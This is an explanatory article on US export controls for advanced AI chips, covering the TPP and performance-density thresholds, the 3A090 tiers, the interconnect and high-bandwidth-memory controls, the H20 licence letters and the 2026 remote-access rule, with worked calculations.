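# Export controls on advanced AI chips: thresholds, control lists, buyer classes, quotas and pre-approval

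## What does an export control on AI chips do?

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods abroad without a government's permission. Export controls on AI chips cover the processors that train and run large artificial intelligence models. They specify which processors need permission, who may receive them, and sometimes how many. The United States has had the most elaborate controls of this kind since October 2022, aimed chiefly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them.

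### What the chips do

A large AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers run text through it in fragments called tokens, compare the token it predicts with the one that comes next, and adjust the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, called matrices. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these operations at once, while an AI accelerator (or AI chip), such as Nvidia's H100, has thousands of small arithmetic units that do them in parallel.

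A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one such operation on numbers with a fractional part. Working out the price of 1.5 kilograms of apples at 2.40 a kilogram takes one. FLOP measures the total work in a task, such as training one model, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures a machine's speed. Many writers, including Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, write FLOP/s as FLOPS, which is easy to misread as the plural of FLOP.

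The totals are enormous. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token: two to compute the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For a model with 400 billion parameters and four trillion tokens of text, that gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A single chip at full speed would therefore need 10¹⁰ seconds, or a little over 300 years, to do 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips would need twelve days at full speed, or about a month at 40 per cent of their peak, which is more realistic. Al Ramiah and colleagues, citing the research group Epoch AI, report that the computing power used for the top models grew 1.5 billion-fold over fourteen years, which means it more than quadrupled each year on average.

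Generating a word with a trained model takes far less arithmetic than training the model, but running it for many users still takes many chips. At one byte per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least five chips, and a service with millions of users has to run many copies.

Arithmetic speed is only part of what makes a chip useful, and a speed figure means little without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the operations per second but makes the results less exact, just as rounding every price on a shopping bill to the nearest euro makes it faster to add up but leaves the total slightly off. AI models tolerate a surprising amount of this rounding.

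Memory bandwidth is how much data per second a chip can move to and from its memory. If memory is too slow, it leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle. Interconnect bandwidth is how much data per second a chip can exchange with other chips. It matters when, for example, ten thousand chips train one model, because they must keep combining their corrections to it. If the work is split among too many chips, they spend more time exchanging data than computing.

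### The parts of a control

A control starts with a list. The American one, the Commerce Control List, gives each kind of good a code and describes it by its technical properties. The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Some sales of a listed good need a licence, which is the government's permission for the transaction, but listing is not itself a ban.

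Whether a control covers a sale depends on the destination, the end user (whoever finally uses the chip) and the end use (what they use it for). US rules sort countries into groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The chip rules treat Macau in the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the American AI chip rules, included an end-use control that required a licence for certain goods bound for a supercomputer in China.

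CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, worked through how the parts combined under the rules of October 2023. An H100 for a buyer in China, or for a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, needed a licence that officials would probably refuse. A Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud also needed a licence for an H100, but would probably get it because its parent company had its headquarters in France. An RTX 4090, an Nvidia card for gamers, could go to a Vietnamese subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu without a licence.

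The rules set how officials review each license application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant shows an unusual reason to approve. Under a presumption of approval, they normally approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its facts.

Some parts of the control are also harder for the seller to check than others. A datasheet shows whether a chip is on the list, and a shipping address shows the destination, but it is much harder to establish who will actually use the chip and for what. The headquarters test of 2023 therefore applied to a sale in a country outside the restricted groups only if the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were going to a company based in an embargoed country. CSET notes that a firm is liable even if it only knows that a violation is likely.

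The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes between exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Shipping chips from the United States to Malaysia is an export, and later shipping them from Malaysia to Thailand is a re-export. A transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A Malaysian company makes a transfer if it sells its servers to another company in Malaysia, or if it keeps them where they are but uses them for a new purpose. Goods that only pass through a country count as exports to their final destination.

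American jurisdiction extends well beyond the American border. It covers US-origin goods wherever they are, and foreign-made goods in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value (25 per cent for most destinations). Under the foreign direct product rule, it also covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. This rule matters a great deal for AI chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones and a chip can go from factory to customer without entering the United States.

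Export controls are hard to apply to rented chips. A Chinese company that rents computing time on chips in a Malaysian data centre ships nothing and buys no hardware. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that "physical export controls" do not apply to such remote access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, Associated Press). The American rule of November 2026 deals with this case.

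### Why governments chose chips

The US government justifies its controls by citing military and intelligence uses. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of citizens. Four of the Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements, had been added because of supercomputers that US officials believed were used for nuclear explosive work.

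A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put more weight on AI models themselves. It was concerned that chips could be used to train "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, and that armies might use these models for unmanned combat systems, battlefield awareness, automatic target recognition, hypersonic weapon guidance and cyber attacks.

By 2026 the language had shifted towards leadership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a conditional route to China for the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, and justified it by "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. The announcement of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), combines a commitment to the worldwide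 adoption of American technology with a promise to keep sensitive technology from threatening national security. (US rules now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI.)

These aims call for different controls. If the aim is to keep chips from weapons laboratories, the buyer's identity matters most. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival country, the total number of chips that reach it matters more, whether the army or a video-streaming company orders them. An export control can serve either aim. If the concern is that very large training runs are dangerous wherever they happen, an export control is a poor fit because it doesn't restrict domestic sales.

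Chips are easier for a government to control than the other things needed to build AI. Software and the parameters of a trained model are easy to copy, much of the training text is on the public internet, and skilled people can change jobs. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can count, and a server with eight H100s weighs well over a hundred kilograms. Few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading accelerators sold outside China, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor. A rule that binds a handful of companies therefore reaches most of the world's supply. The United States also tried to control models, with a licence requirement on certain model parameters in January 2025. It never enforced that requirement and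 formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rule.

China's policy of military-civil fusion, which ties civilian research to the defence industry, is also an argument for controlling chips by their properties and not only by their users. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the policy makes it hard to tell which items are for a forbidden use, and so weakens controls that depend on what the seller knows. The bureau was writing about American help with chipmaking, but the argument also applies to the chips themselves, because a hospital and a missile designer could use identical H100s.

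A control that does not distinguish between a hospital and a missile designer will stop both. Computing power is also only a stand-in for what governments fear. As algorithms improve, the same result takes less computing, so a fixed limit lets more capable models through every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a global regime that could halt dangerous training runs, accept this but still prefer to regulate computing power because officials can measure it and act before a dangerous model exists. That seems a fair reason to start with chips, but it does not settle where to set the limit.

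### The American rules, 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security creates entry 3A090 and requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to China.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrites the technical limits and extends the licence requirement to over 40 more countries.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory to the control list.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries.
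- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security moves H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that companies with headquarters in China need a licence wherever they operate.
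- November 2026: BIS brings in a licence requirement for chips in data centres abroad that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, in force from 19 November, as Morrison Foerster reports.

One government made all of these decisions and reversed itself twice in four years. But in the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security committed to replacing its own controls with shared ones if a multilateral export control regime, a standing group of states with a common list, adopted controls on the same technology.

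States that wanted to run export controls on AI chips together would have to agree closely on rules that Washington has so far set alone, because if one member restricts a chip and another does not, buyers will get it from the second. They would have to decide how much computing power puts a chip on the control list, and whether its memory or interconnect also counts. They would also have to settle who updates the list when a new generation of chips appears, and whether a single member can block a change. For buyers, they would need to agree on who may order freely, and whether a company operating abroad is still treated according to its home country. Finally, they would have to decide whether to cap what each country or buyer receives, who would accept a smaller share, which sales need approval before shipment, and who gives that approval.

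## How is a chip's computing power measured against a limit?

Export controls on powerful chips need a measure of computing power that gives companies in different countries the same number for the same chip. In October 2022, the US formula multiplied trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operations. Exporters told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that this was ambiguous, because the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation" and the calculation could be done in more than one way. BIS considered publishing a guide, but in October 2023 it instead rewrote the entry to use two measures, total processing performance and performance density, together with a test of what the chip is for.

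### Total processing performance

BIS counts multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third: D = A × B + C. It defines total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. In practice an exporter can take the trillions of operations per second on the datasheet and multiply by the bit length.

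The speed is the chip's theoretical peak, which BIS assumes is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so multiplying a 4-bit parameter by a 16-bit value counts as a 16-bit operation. If the chip supports several precisions, the exporter calculates the TPP for each and uses the highest. The main limit, a TPP of 4,800, corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

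For the fastest version of the H100, the calculation looks like this:

| Precision | Peak speed (trillions of operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | about 4,300 |
| 16-bit | 989 | about 15,800 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | about 15,800 |

The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the main limit. The 16-bit and 8-bit results are about the same because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Counting the highest result matters because the H100's 64-bit result alone would be below the limit.

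Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, twice the figure in the table. That speed assumes sparsity, meaning that two of every four entries in a matrix are zero and the chip can skip them. BIS tells exporters to use the speed for dense matrices, which don't have this pattern. This is probably because the higher figure counts multiplications that the chip never does, and applies only to models whose developers have set half of the parameters to zero in the right arrangement. If sparsity counted, two chips with the same speed on dense matrices could have TPPs that differed by a factor of two.

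### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area is the full area of every logic die with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. CSET notes that such dies are usually made with processes of 16 nanometres or below. A Commerce Department official said that caches, the small memories built into a logic die, count towards the area, but separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory do not. Dies with flat transistors do not count either, so a designer cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding an older, cheaper die.

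The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives

15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4.

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with many small ones. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip, has a TPP of about 1,940, far below the limit of 4,800, but eight L4s have about the same combined TPP as an H100. BIS could have lowered the limit to 1,600 instead, but CSET explains that this would also have restricted discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control.

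The V100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000, slightly higher than the L4's. Its die is almost three times as large, so its density is only about 2.5, against 6.6 for the L4. Density is a rough measure of how modern a chip is, and modern chips generally use less electricity per operation, which matters a lot to anyone running thousands of them.

### The two tiers of 3A090

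Entry 3A090 has two paragraphs for AI chips, and a data-centre chip falls under one of them if it matches any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The last row has no upper limit on TPP, but a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more already falls under paragraph a. The H100 and the L4 fall under paragraph a, and the V100 falls under neither paragraph. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a TPP of 4,992 and a density of 6.0. Both figures are just over the thresholds for paragraph a, which suggests that BIS set those thresholds with that chip in mind.

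Paragraph a covers the chips that worry BIS most, and paragraph b covers weaker ones that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. The 2023 rule made data-centre chips in paragraph b eligible for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. A seller who wants to ship one of these chips to China must notify BIS, which has 25 days to review the sale with other agencies. If they don't object, the seller can ship without an ordinary licence.

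These limits still stand in December 2026. A February 2025 correction to the entry kept all six numbers, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) again used the entry's definition of TPP when it eased its policy on H200 sales to China, and set a ceiling of 21,000 for the chips that could benefit. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that guidance from 31 May treats both paragraphs as in force. The latest rule, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), changes who needs a licence and where, but neither its summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes new chip limits.

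### What the limits force on a designer

Suppose a company wants to make the fastest data-centre chip that it can sell without falling under 3A090. If the TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400, the density has to stay below 3.2. Just under 2,400, the die area must therefore be more than

2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimetres.

From 2,400 up to 4,800, the density has to stay below 1.6. Just under 4,800, the area must be more than

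4,800 ÷ 1.6 = 3,000 square millimetres.

There is a jump in between: as the TPP crosses 2,400, the minimum area doubles from 750 to 1,500.

A chipmaking machine can print about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so a 750-square-millimetre die is feasible but close to the maximum. A 3,000-square-millimetre chip would need at least four dies. It would have nearly four times the silicon of an H100 but less than a third of its computing power, which is about twelve times as much silicon per unit of TPP. The 750-square-millimetre design needs about six times as much silicon per unit of TPP as the H100.

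Since the whole logic die counts, a designer can fill the extra area with cache, or take a large existing die and switch off most of its arithmetic units. Nvidia's H20, made for China, had a TPP of about 2,370 on a die the size of the H100's. The density limit therefore allows weak chips but makes it expensive to build a strong system out of them. Seven chips with a TPP just under 2,400 would match an H100 on paper, but they would take over 5,000 square millimetres of silicon, and the buyer would also have to house, power and connect seven devices instead of one.

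The workaround still works for chips with a TPP below 1,600, where no density limit applies. At the H100's density, a chip with a TPP of 1,590 would need only about 82 square millimetres, and ten of them would have roughly the same total TPP as an H100. The difficulty for the buyer would be getting the ten chips to work together efficiently.

Density is also harder to check than TPP, because datasheets list speed but often omit die area. CSET examined more than 100 chips and could not find the die area for some of them. A customs officer in an allied country would have the same difficulty unless the manufacturer supplied the figure.

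### Gaming chips and the data-centre test

Graphics cards for video games do much the same arithmetic as AI accelerators, and the best ones would easily exceed the density limits. The 2023 rule therefore excludes from the list any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is on the list but qualifies for the notification route, even if its density is very high.

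Nvidia's RTX 4080 gaming card, for example, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8. It would fall under paragraph a if Nvidia sold it for data centres, but this entry does not control it as a gaming card. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so a seller had to notify BIS before shipping it to China. Nvidia responded with a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP just under 4,800.

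According to CSET, officials and compliance lawyers treat a chip as a data-centre chip if it has features meant for data centres, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection, or if the company promotes it for data centres in press releases or datasheets. Nvidia has used the same die design for the RTX 4090 and the L40S, a data-centre card with a TPP of about 5,900. The L40S needs an ordinary licence for China, while the 2023 rule required only notification for the RTX 4090.

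BIS wanted the exclusion so that 3A090 would not cover more and more consumer chips as they improved. There is also a technical case for it. An RTX 4090 is a poor choice for training a very large model because it has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and no fast direct link to other cards. But a buyer can still put gaming cards in a server and run smaller models on them, however the cards are marketed. The exclusion is the weakest part of the measure because it depends on the seller's intentions as well as the chip's properties. BIS seems to have recognized this problem, since it asked the public how to make the exclusion more precise.

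### Hard cases

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length stops a company from escaping the limit by quoting the speed at a different precision, but it doesn't make all precisions equally useful. A chip that does just under 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and one that does just under 1,200 trillion at 4 bits both have a total processing performance (TPP) just under 4,800. For a model that works well with 4-bit numbers, the second chip is four times as fast at the same TPP. Developers often run trained models at 4 bits but usually train them at higher precision, so the limit restricts chips for training models more than chips for running them.

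Low precision can also push the score up. Circuits for multiplying short numbers are much smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra does about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, for TPPs of 40,000 and 60,000, and the higher one counts. Blackwell Ultra would be on the list with either score, but the difference could matter for a chip close to a limit.

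Exporters have to add up the TPP of everything on the same circuit board, as CSET explains, so splitting a processor into several dies does not help a designer avoid the control. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 700 square millimetres has a density of 2.9, so the control does not cover it. Two of these chips on one board have a TPP of 4,000 and the same density, which puts the board in paragraph b. Three have a TPP of 6,000, which puts the board in paragraph a. If the company puts each chip on its own board, the control covers none of them, even if the buyer then installs them in the same server.

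A bare die can have a higher TPP than the finished product because manufacturers often disable part of the die during testing and packaging. Contract factories such as TSMC receive a design file, but CSET reports that they have no technology for calculating TPP and performance density from it, so they mostly rely on what the customer tells them.

BIS has responded to this with cruder indicators. In 2023 it told factories to investigate designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Since January 2025, factories and packaging firms have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). One way to do that involves a statement that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The 30 billion limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion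 from 2029, according to PolicyRisk. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

Total processing performance (TPP) is based on a chip's peak speed, and real training runs fall well short of that speed. Two chips with equal TPP can perform very differently if one has slow memory or bad software. Measured speed is a better guide to a chip's usefulness, but it depends on the model and the programmer's skill. It is also much easier to manipulate, because a manufacturer could sell a chip with slow software and release a faster version after export.

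Measuring a chip's computing power against a limit relies on the manufacturer to describe its product honestly. But for the chips it may now approve for China case by case, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent laboratory to confirm their technical capabilities before export.

### Limits on chips, clusters and training runs

All of these figures describe a single device. They do not limit how many devices a buyer can own or how long the buyer can run them, which are the other two things that determine how large a model the buyer can train.

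American rules also set limits for whole systems. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure. This limit suits machines for scientific simulation, such as nuclear weapons research, better than it suits AI clusters, which could be very fast at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI models use and still stay below the limit at 32 and 64 bits. BIS has also said that the definition is not meant to cover computers connected over long distances through the internet. The November 2026 rule on rented chips instead sets its limit in TPP, at 12 million, which equals about 760 H100s.

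A limit on a training run applies to the total number of operations, regardless of which chips perform them. The January 2025 licence requirement for model parameters used such a limit, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. At 40 per cent of peak performance, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips just under 2,400 TPP, which 3A090 does not control, would take a little over six months. The chip limit would therefore make the run slower and much more expensive but would not prevent it.

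A chip limit can also be too strict, because it applies to a hospital's single H100, which a cluster limit or a training limit would not cover.

The chip limit is nevertheless the easiest of the three to enforce at a border, because a chip's TPP and density are known before it is sold. A cluster limit requires officials to know what else the buyer owns, which can change after the sale. A training limit requires them to know how the developer used the machines, which usually means getting records from the developer or the data centre.

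## Should memory bandwidth and interconnect speed count too?

Total processing performance (TPP) and performance density measure only arithmetic, but for some work a chip spends far longer fetching numbers from memory or exchanging results with other chips than calculating. Since 2022, American officials have added an interconnect test, dropped it, put memory itself on the control list and then restricted a chip because of its bandwidth.

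### Why generating text depends on memory

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, and *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) counts only two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Take a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, running on one H100. The chip's memory bandwidth is about 3,350 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and it does 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Each token then takes:

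- reading: 70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 21 milliseconds
- arithmetic: (2 × 70 billion) ÷ 1,979 trillion per second ≈ 0.07 milliseconds

The arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and the chip produces at most 48 tokens per second. Doubling its TPP would change almost nothing, while doubling its memory bandwidth would nearly double its output. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which shortens both times.) Engineers express this as the "roofline" formula:

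attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read).

Companies get more out of a chip by serving many users at once, because reading the parameters once can produce a token for each user. In this example, arithmetic would become the limit at about 300 users. But the chip also has to read stored data about each user's conversation separately, so memory bandwidth still matters at that scale.

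By contrast, the chip can process all the tokens in a user's prompt together when reading it. Engineers call this phase prefill and the writing phase decoding. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that for Alibaba's Qwen3 model, decoding moves about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

Training is more like prefill. *Defying Moore*, a study of AI chip design, measured an A100 training BERT, an early language model. Operations limited by arithmetic took 73 per cent of the time, and operations limited by memory bandwidth took 17 per cent. Those measurements leave out the links between chips, but the study cites a finding by Klenk and colleagues that perfect exchange of corrections would speed up training by 10 to 40 per cent. This implies that the exchange took about 9 to 29 per cent of the time.

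Interconnect speed matters for running trained models (inference) too. *Efficient LLM Inference*, an Nvidia Research study (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), treats synchronisation between chips as one of the basic limits on inference, along with memory bandwidth and capacity.

### The interconnect test of 2022

The October 2022 rule listed a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). The A100 met both conditions, with links of exactly 600 GB/s.

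Some analysts thought the rule was very strict. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* predicted that no chip that passed it could run large transformers, the kind of model behind most AI text, efficiently. But a chip only had to miss one of the two conditions, and Nvidia chose the links:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 600 |
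| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 (for China) | about 15,800 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 (for China) | about 2,370 | 4,000 | 900 |

The A800 and H800 were essentially the A100 and H100 with slower links. Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit speed, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

The H800's interconnect bandwidth is four-ninths of the H100's, so exchanging the same data between chips takes 2.25 times as long. If this exchange takes up 9 to 29 per cent of a training run on H100s, the run would take roughly 11 to 36 per cent longer on H800s. This rough estimate assumes that all the data goes over the slower links, although large clusters also use a separate network between servers, and that programmers do nothing to adapt.

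The Chinese company DeepSeek adapted to the H800's reduced interconnect speed. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* notes that DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 explains that the company set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. This left about 15 per cent fewer units for computation, but the company could still train the model.

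According to CSET, BIS concluded that the redesigned chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS dropped the interconnect test in October 2023. By then, Nvidia had been able to sell the H800 in China for almost seven months. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributes such gaps to overreliance on static technical criteria.

Before the change, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had said that a limit on computing power alone would be simpler than looking for a "sweet spot" between computing power and interconnect bandwidth. But CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* warned that such a limit could also cover gaming chips, then a market of $40 billion a year. BIS addressed that problem with the exclusion for chips not sold for data centres.

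The A800 and H800 are evidence against requiring a chip to meet both the TPP and interconnect conditions. They are often taken as proof that interconnect bandwidth is a bad measure, which they support less well. Because BIS required both conditions, the interconnect condition could only exempt chips. If BIS had listed every data-centre chip that met either one, the H800's TPP alone would have put it on the list.

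### The H20 and the letters of April 2025

Once the interconnect test was gone, Nvidia could restore full-speed links. The H20 had an interconnect speed of 900 GB/s, the same as the H100's and more than twice the H800's, and its memory was faster than the H100's. It was weak only in arithmetic, with about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

In the example above, the H20 reads the 70 gigabytes of parameters in 17.5 milliseconds and needs about 0.5 milliseconds for the arithmetic. It can therefore generate about 57 tokens per second, 19 per cent more than the H100. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives nearly the same advantage, 20 per cent more tokens per second at the peak. It also reports a 25 per cent shorter wait between tokens when the chip serves few users at once.

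The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once. Its arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. These figures again leave out the data stored for each conversation. The H20 is also slow at training models from scratch. It is therefore faster than an H100 only for some work, but that work has become more important. The Institute for Progress points out that developers now generate large amounts of text to train models, both as synthetic data and in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. A chip that generates text quickly can therefore speed up part of training too.

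On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China and the other countries in Group D:5. According to Nvidia's statement in *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (Tom's Hardware), the requirement also covered any chips "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion. It later recorded $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s (NVIDIA, 2025).

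Officials also cited the risk that buyers would put H20s into supercomputers. The Institute for Progress had calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach the limit of 200 petaflops at 32 bits, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about 1.3 million. The calculation uses the chip's speed in TF32, a shortened Nvidia format. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed, about 4,500 chips would reach the limit, but buyers would still have had to split the order among nearly 300 separate clusters to stay below it.

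BIS can send such a letter quickly because it binds the company that receives it without changing the control list. The letter is a poor model for other governments because a customs officer in Japan or the Netherlands can't apply a threshold that exists only in a letter to an American company. BIS has since published a memory figure in its H200 policy of January 2026, which is open only to chips with a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*.

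### The control on high-bandwidth memory

BIS had already restricted memory as a component. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists a country-wide control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) among the measures of 2 December 2024. This control mainly affects the AI chips China makes for itself. Huawei can design a processor, but it also needs HBM, and few companies can make competitive HBM.

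The new entry, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, calculated by dividing the memory's bandwidth by the area of the package or stack. Each memory stack on an H100 moves about 670 GB/s. If its area is between 100 and 125 square millimetres, its density is between 5.4 and 6.7. Each memory chip on an RTX 4090 gaming card moves 84 GB/s and takes up 168 square millimetres, for a density of 0.5. The measure therefore separates stacked memory by a wide margin from the flat memory in gaming cards and ordinary computers.

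The figure of 3.3 that some descriptions give as the limit is the ceiling for a licence exception. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* uses 3.3 as the limit and estimates a density of 3.1 for HBM2, the second generation, and 3.7 to 4.6 for its successor, HBM2E. If these estimates are right, HBM2 is on the control list, but some sellers can ship it without an ordinary licence. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* limits the exception to companies headquartered in the United States or a group of close partner countries, and excludes those with a parent company based in an embargoed country or Macau.

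In AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), Grunewald and Akula describe several gaps in the control. The first was that Chinese companies had time to stockpile before it took effect. Washington had signalled the control for nine months, during which Huawei and Baidu reportedly stockpiled six million Samsung stacks. Chinese companies bought another seven million in the month between the announcement and the effective date. Grunewald and Akula estimate that these stocks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, at eight stacks each. That assumes every finished chip works, and with the 70 per cent success rate they use elsewhere, the total would be about 1.1 million.

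Equipment is another gap. Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell China older lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and the control doesn't cover tools for hybrid bonding, a way of joining memory layers that future HBM will probably need. BIS also left CXMT, China's leading memory maker, off the Entity List. Grunewald and Akula attribute that omission to lobbying by Japan, where the equipment maker Tokyo Electron earned 45 per cent of its revenue from the Chinese market. They think Chinese companies could make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, but they call the estimate highly uncertain.

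The control also covered memory stacks sold on their own, but not memory already attached to a processor. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove them. SemiAnalysis judges that this trade has stopped, based on the companies' revenues returning to normal.

The same gap existed without any trickery. An H20 has six stacks of HBM, so an order for 1.3 million H20s would bring almost eight million stacks into China, more than the companies stockpiled in that last month. The buyers couldn't move these stacks to a Huawei processor, but they could use them to run AI models.

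The Institute for Progress proposed two ways to close this gap. BIS could restrict every data-centre chip with HBM that would need a licence if sold separately, or it could add memory bandwidth to the limits in 3A090. The first option needs no new definitions, but it would probably catch old chips such as the V100, which BIS deliberately excluded in 2023, because even HBM2 is well above a density of 2 by The Next Platform's estimates. A limit on total bandwidth could separate the V100, at 900 GB/s, from the H20, at 4,000 GB/s.

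### How well do combined measures predict performance?

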